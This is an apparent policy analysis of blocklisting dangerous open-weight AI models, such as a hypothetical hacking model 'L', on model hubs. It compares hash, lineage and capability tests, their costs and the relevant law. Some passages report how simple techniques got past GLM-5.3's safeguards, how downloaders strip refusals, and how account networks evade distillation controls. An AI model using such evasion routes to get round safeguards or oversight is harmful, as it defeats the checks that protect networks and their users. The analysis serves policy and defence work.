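If the threshold stays fixed, more models will pass it every year. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Before K3, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed "The Last Ones".

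Eventually a fixed entry might cover most new general-purpose models, including many that people use for ordinary programming. Hubs would face heavy pressure to ignore it, and blocking one model would achieve little if dozens of others could do the same.

Moonshot's threshold rises as closed models improve. Moonshot says that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, an open-weight developer can release a more dangerous model whenever its closed competitors have done so first. The rule keeps the list short, but the existence of a stronger model does not protect a network that L could break into.

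A fixed threshold with a review date seems better suited to a blocklist, because the harm stays the same but defenders may adapt to it. Software companies fix known flaws, and hospitals may eventually have AI systems that can stop an attack like L's. The keeper of the list could then raise the threshold or remove the entry, and would have to publish the evidence for doing so.

The test would also need replacing periodically. A flaw that was new in 2026 may have a published solution by 2028, so a later model could get the same score by remembering it. Tests can also become too easy. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, no public test of exploiting flaws was hard enough to measure it. This is less of a problem for a fixed threshold than for a ranking of the best models, but a test on which nearly every model gets full marks no longer shows which ones could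 cause the harm.

### What it would cost to screen a hub

Suppose, for illustration, that a hub hosts 2 million models, a short automated test costs $10 per model, and a full test costs $500. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 cost about $500. That figure may be too high for many models, since AISI estimates that an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost only $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices. However, the $500 doesn't include staff costs.

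| Plan | Models tested | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 2 million | $500 | $1 billion |
| Short test for every model | 2 million | $10 | $20 million |
| Full test only above a size limit that 1% of models exceed | 20,000 | $500 | $10 million |
| Short test for every model, then a full test for the top 2% | 2 million, then 40,000 | $10, then $500 | $40 million |

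No hub is likely to pay $1 billion, so hubs would need to decide which models to test first. Size is a convenient guide because a program can count the weights in an uploaded file. Training compute would arguably be a better guide to ability, but it can't be read from the weights, so the hub would have to trust the uploader's figure. A compute limit can also be too high to catch the models that matter. L's training, for example, took less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

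Small specialised models are the main problem for either filter. A size limit of 20 billion weights would include L but exclude R1's student with 14 billion, which did about as well at competition mathematics as the one with 70 billion. It would also exclude Protenix-v1, the open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, which has only 368 million weights, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has about 1 billion.

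Distillation makes this worse, because its usual purpose is to put a large model's abilities into a smaller one. A hub that tested only large models would miss many distilled ones.

The last plan in the table avoids a size limit by giving every model a short test, and it costs a twenty-fifth as much as testing everything fully. It depends on the quality of the short test, because a poor one would let dangerous models through without full testing. One test cannot cover hacking, biology and image generation, so the hub would first sort uploads by type and use a different test for each. Each harm added to the list, new upload and revision of a test would increase the cost.

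### Who tests open-weight models, and how fast

CAISI and AISI, which run the most prominent government tests of open-weight models, choose models that might be the most capable of their kind. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its comparison because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. This is sensible for a small staff, but it leaves the thousands of fine-tuned versions on hubs untested. The institutes publish assessments without passing or failing models, and neither keeps a blocklist.

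Their speed varies. K3 became available on 16 July 2026, and the joint assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July but includes a share valuation from 17 July, so the final version must have appeared at least a month after the release.

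By then, anyone who wanted GLM-5.2 could have downloaded it. K3's schedule was more useful, because for 11 days people could use the model through Moonshot's service but could not download it. K3.1 Pro had a similar gap: it was released on 23 October, with weights due by 4 November. If developers routinely left such a gap, an evaluator could test a leading model before its weights spread. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the safeguards for open-weight models, though mainly as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses.

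Private companies can add to the testing capacity. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that the company hosted itself, ranging from short technical exercises to open-ended research on real targets. The largest models need many chips to run. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, these would fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $105 an hour to rent at the price used earlier.

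Staff would limit testing more than chips would. If one team spent a week on each of the 20,000 models above the size limit in the example, it would need about 385 years. Automated tests are much faster, but people still have to inspect borderline results, catch cheating and hear appeals. The White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models adds little help because it reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models.

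### Capability in European law

Legislators have tried to define models by what they can do, most fully in the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission states in its guidelines that it expects this threshold to change as models improve. A model could therefore fall below the threshold without becoming less dangerous.

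The Act says that evaluators should judge these abilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but leaves the Commission to specify them later. Until then, the compute threshold remains the main test. The Commission also concluded that it could not feasibly write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. A blocklist is easier to write because it needs to describe only a few dangerous abilities rather than general competence.

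The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" on its own initiative, or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model is below the compute threshold. It could in principle use that power on a distilled student, but not on most specialised models, because the rules apply only to general-purpose ones. The guidelines include models that play chess or simulate the weather among their examples of out-of-scope models, however much compute went into them. A model that only predicted the shapes of proteins would presumably be out of scope too.

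The EU's appeal procedure is a good starting point for a blocklist. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold can submit benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The developer's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new evidence.

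The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A blocklist for open weights should probably follow the same rule, since people who download a model can remove its refusals and switch off any separate filter. But six months would be a long wait for a small developer whose model an evaluator had listed by mistake. A hub could keep the model offline during an appeal and promise a second test within, say, two weeks.

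### Purpose, and the "precursor" traits

Other legislators regulate models by the purpose they were made for. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a version of an image generator that someone has fine-tuned for this purpose, but not a general image generator merely because it can produce such images when misused. This is close to Thorn's category 2c.

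The definition does not depend on weights or lineage, so it also covers a student model or an independent rebuild if someone made it for that purpose. Purpose is hard to prove, as Invoke found with models that can undress people. Prosecutors can use messages, advertisements and training data as evidence, but a hub often has only the upload and its description.

A tester who checks whether a model can produce abuse images may break the law by creating them. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. A capability list for this harm would need a similar exemption in every country where its evaluators worked.

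A rule about purpose would be of little use for L, because nobody made L to break into networks. Similarly, the hacking ability of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro grew out of broad training that included some security material.

A bill in the US Congress goes much further in the other direction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

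A blocklist entry that named only a trait would invite the same objection. K3, GLM-5.2 and both versions of K3.1 Pro can all exploit software flaws to some degree, so an entry for "models that can exploit software flaws" would cover all of them. The evaluator would still have to choose a test and a score, and unless the entry stated them, a developer could not know before releasing a model whether hubs would be allowed to host it.

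## Which target catches which copies, and is an incomplete list worth having?

With perfect tests, a capability list would classify all six relatives of L correctly. But no hub has perfect tests or enough money to test every upload, so file and lineage lists are still useful. The table shows what each kind of list would do if it named L.

| Relative of L | File list | Lineage list | Capability list |
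|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Compressed copy | Misses | Blocks | Blocks if the ability survives compression |
| Fine-tuned version | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Defused version | Allows | Blocks, perhaps wrongly | Allows if the ability stays suppressed |
| Student | Misses | Misses | Blocks if it learned enough from L |
| Rebuild | Misses | Misses | Blocks if it matches L's break-in ability |

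The file list catches only the exact copy, because compression and fine-tuning both change the hash. It lets the defused version through, as it should, but it would also let through a version that someone had trained to be more dangerous. It misses the student and the rebuild because they are different files.

The lineage list covers the exact copy, the compressed copy and the fine-tuned version because all three inherit L's weights, and current weight tests reliably recognise models changed in these ordinary ways. It blocks the defused version for the same reason. It misses the student and the rebuild, which inherited none of L's weights.

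Fine-tuned versions shared as adapters need a separate rule. Cisco counts adapters as derived models, but an adapter, such as the add-on that LoRA trains, does not contain the model. If the company with the customer-service records uploaded only its adapter, a weight test would find none of L's weights. However, the adapter is useless without L, and its configuration file normally lists the model it needs, so a hub could check that file instead.

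On a capability list, the exact copy needs no new test, because a matching hash shows that it will perform as L did. The compressed copy needs one, because rounding the weights can reduce a model's ability. The fine-tuned version kept the break-in ability and would fail the test if the evaluator elicited it. The defused version passes if modest retraining does not restore the ability. Whether the student and the rebuild pass depends on how much of the ability each acquired, and the list would rightly allow either one if it acquired too little to fail the test.

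### Letting a defused model through

The weight test correctly identifies the defused version as a descendant of L, but a lineage list wrongly blocks it because the list's rule treats descent as proof of danger. A hub could fix this by exempting descendants that pass a capability test, but it would have to decide how far the exemption extends. If it covered everything made from the defused version, someone could restore the break-in ability and upload the result under the same exemption.

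Attaching the exemption to a hash would prevent this. The hub would keep a second list, of exact files that it allows despite their descent from a listed model. Copies of the defused version would go through at once, while any altered version would come under L's entry again until someone tested it. But a hospital that fine-tuned the defused version on its own records would have to wait for a test before it could share the result.

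### What each kind of list asks of a hub

| | File list | Lineage list | Capability list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A matching hash | Similar weights, plus dates or documents that show which model came first | A score on a named test, with its settings and number of attempts |
| Who can produce it | The hub | The hub, if it has L's fingerprint, with an outside expert for disputes | A government institute or specialist company, or the hub for short tests |
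| Speed | Almost immediate | Fast for the comparison, slower if a person reviews the match | One to several weeks for a leading model |
| Cost per upload | Almost nothing | Little computing, but some staff time | About $10 for a short test or $500 for a full one in the earlier illustration, before staff |
| More likely error | Missing an altered copy | Blocking a harmless relative | Missing an ability that the test did not bring out |
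| What an uploader could contest | Whether the original file belonged on the list | Which model came first, the threshold, or whether the dangerous ability remains | The choice of test, its settings, or a score close to the threshold |

A lineage check takes less computation per listed model as the list grows, because Cisco's kit saves the features it extracts from a model. A hub would have to read each upload only once and could then compare it with every listed model. Most of the effort would go into having people investigate the matches.

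Faster capability tests tend to give less certain results. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. CAISI took 22 days to complete its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2.

If a hub had listed K3 based on that preliminary assessment, Moonshot would have had grounds to appeal. K3 did not run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot could have cited the failed tasks, and the evaluator could have cited the completed attack, so an entry has to state beforehand which test decides whether a model is listed.

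Developers and evaluators may also disagree about what a test measures. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of how well models find known security flaws. A technical analysis, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), objects that the benchmark measures something other than finding a flaw, and notes that CyberGym's own paper reports 759 crashes, of which people could confirm only nine as previously unknown flaws.

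### Is one unlisted equivalent enough to defeat the list?

The argument against lineage lists is that an attacker does not need L itself, only a model that can do what L does. If one group distils a capable student from L and publishes it under another name, everyone else can download the student without the money and skill that making it may take.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on improving security. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local computer. Someone with so little skill could hardly have distilled a model, but wouldn't need to if a good enough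 one were already on a hub.

A list can also give false assurance. A company that finds no warning on the student model's page may assume that someone has tested the model. A hub could reduce this risk by showing whether it has tested a model's abilities, only compared the model with listed ones, or done neither.

Supporters of a list can answer that most people take what is easy to get. Copying L means downloading about 60 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing and requires no skill, while rebuilding it would cost at least $5.5 million. This argument is weaker for distillation. Training s1, the student that learned from 1,000 worked solutions, took about seven H100-hours, or $21 at $3 an hour. Its makers also had to select good examples and start from a strong open model, and s1 learned mathematics, not how to break into networks. A student starting from random weights would need far more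 computing. Cost therefore deters casual imitators, but it may not stop a competent group that already has a good base model.

Police operations against malware show that a disruption can be worthwhile even if it does not last. Uren reports that Bumblebee, a program that criminals used to install other malware, was back by October 2024 after police disrupted it in May. Another service, SystemBC, returned within three months, and DanaBot within six. Criminals still had to spend time reworking their attacks, and sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with. A blocklist would probably disrupt attackers less, because malware services depend on servers that police can seize, while many copies of L would be on private computers.

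How much an equivalent model matters also depends on the harm. A capable hacking group needs only one good model. With abuse imagery, each additional person who obtains a model can do further harm, so blocking re-uploads of known models, as Civitai does, is useful even if equivalents exist.

### How much time could a list buy?

If an attacker does not yet have L when hubs block it, a list delays them until an equally dangerous, unlisted model becomes available to download. Nobody has measured this delay directly, but several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how quickly developers catch up with one another.

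Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before the release of a model's weights a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, but the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Several earlier flagship models, going back to 2024, were two to six months behind at launch.

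Other general measurements fall within that range. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the leading open-weight models since January 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models, puts the gap at about 4.4 months. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

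The gap seems somewhat wider for hacking. AISI's estimate was four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a wider gap on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months). If some developers train on material that resembles the public tests, the private ones are the better guide.

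None of these gaps measures the delay a list would cause. If L had equalled the best closed models at release, another open-weight developer might need four to seven months to match it. But L would more likely be some months behind them already, like most open-weight models, and its open-weight competitors might be close to matching it.

Raschka's dates suggest how much progress a blocklist could keep from people who download models. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro's score matched that of closed models from 93 days earlier, and Ergo's matched that of closed models from 177 days earlier. If every hub had removed K3.1 Pro that day, people looking for a model to download would have lost at most 84 days of progress, and less if any other open-weight model scored between the two.

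For hacking, the delay could have been even shorter. K3's weights were due by 27 July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A hub that listed K3 on the day its weights came out would have gained about a month before a stronger model was available. If the hub had first waited 22 days for a full assessment, as with GLM-5.2, it would have gained about ten days.

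Keeping a dangerous model closed can give defenders more time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. About five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic researchers found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

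Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had tested. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), so it did not fully replace the best closed models. The larger difference from a blocklist is timing. Anthropic's defenders had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, but when an evaluator lists an open-weight model like L after its release, attackers may have had it for as long as defenders.

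A month matters only if defenders can use it. A browser company may be able to fix a flaw and update most of its users in that time, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't. Published fixes can even help attackers until they reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The list also gains defenders no time if a model as dangerous as L is already on the hubs when L's entry appears.

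People with ordinary computers may have to wait longer for a substitute. K3.1 Pro would need about 35 H100 chips, while the compressed copy of L runs on a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips took up to a year to match the best models. If L were unusually capable for its size, removing it could hold back a lone hacker for months longer than a group able to rent a cluster. Other kinds of model may also take longer to replace. Outsiders needed 21 months to overtake AlphaFold 3, though they came close after six.

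### Using all three targets together

A blocklist could use capability tests to decide which models to list, weight tests to extend each entry to the model's descendants, and hashes to block known files. An evaluator would test L and publish the reasons for listing it. Hubs would then share L's hashes and weight fingerprint.

A hub would run the least demanding checks first. It would block the exact copy of L automatically by its hash. The weight test would flag the compressed and fine-tuned versions, and the hub would hold them until a person confirmed the match. It would allow the defused version once that version had passed its own test and its hash was on the list of exceptions. The hub would have to find the student and the rebuild through a short capability test, a complaint or the developer's description.

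If an evaluator then listed the student, the entry would also cover the student's descendants, which would save a lot of testing. Suppose people make 200 versions of L and 50 of the student. Testing every model, including L and the student, would take 252 full tests. Lineage entries would require only two, plus one for each version whose maker asks for an exception.

Covering a whole lineage with one entry also makes mistakes more serious. If the evaluator wrongly lists L, hubs will block all 200 versions, so listing a lineage should require stronger evidence than listing a single file. A successful appeal should release every version that hubs blocked only because it descends from L.

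The combination would not cover models that L or any other listed model descends from. Listing K3.1 Pro, for example, would leave K3 available, and a company with enough computing power could train K3 further, as Moonshot did. Blocking K3 as well would deny all its users a much less capable model because of something few organisations could do with it. It seems more reasonable to leave K3 on the hubs and test the leading models made from it.

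### Requiring developers to name their teachers

Hubs could find more students if developers had to disclose which models each student had learned from. Software companies already use bills of materials, which list a program's components so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Cisco proposes a similar record for AI models. It would list the base model, the main datasets, any models that generated training text, the teacher models, and the reward models that graded answers during reinforcement learning. It would also include how the model was derived, its licences, and who still has access to it after release.

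A bill of materials could cover cases that laws have missed. New York's abandoned distillation clause did not cover a student model whose teacher only graded its answers, but the developer would have to name that teacher in a bill of materials. A hub could also search these records whenever an evaluator added a model to the blocklist, and find students of that model that had been online for months.

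If a developer names L as a teacher, the student should be tested rather than automatically blocked. Many students of L would gain little of its break-in ability, and developers would have a strong reason to leave L out if naming it meant being blocked from the hub.

A dishonest developer could still lie, and the behavioural tests available so far would rarely prove it. The requirement would help anyway, because if honest developers named their teacher models, investigators could focus their tests on models with missing or implausible records. A hub could also make false records a breach of its terms. If a developer left L out of a model's record but admitted elsewhere to using it, the hub could then remove the model without having to show that it was dangerous.

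A developer may also train on another model's answers by accident, as DeepSeek says it did. The rule should therefore cover only models that developers knowingly used, and let them write "unknown" when they cannot trace where their data came from. Cisco acknowledges that disclosure is still inconsistent.

### Controlling access to the teacher

The owner of a closed model can try to prevent distillation by limiting who gets its answers and how many. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for the largest AI developers, explains that a student model's ability depends partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power is available for training. The owner can check customers' identities, hide the model's full reasoning, and look for accounts that send many similar requests.

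Determined companies have found ways around these controls. CNAS describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account immediately replaces any that the model's owner closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some closed models are also available from several companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all offer GPT-5.5, for instance, so a developer who divides its requests among them shows each company only part of the pattern. Privacy rules limit what the companies can tell one another, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests or the answers with the models' makers.

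Better safeguards reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, so access controls may slow a large project. They are less likely to stop a small one, because 1,000 questions from an honest-looking account resemble ordinary use. The owner also has to stop every developer who tries to copy the model, because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has absorbed a closed model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

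These controls no longer work once a teacher's weights are public. Z.AI let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, for two weeks, then published the weights under the MIT licence. Anyone who has downloaded them can generate as many answers as their computers allow. Z.AI cannot see their requests and has no account to close. They can also train a student on the model's probabilities, not just its text. The Frontier Model Forum classes distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised.

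L is in the same position. Removing it from the hubs would make it harder for new people to get, but anyone who already had a copy could still generate answers from it. They could also publish those answers as an ordinary text dataset, and other developers could train student models on that dataset without downloading L.
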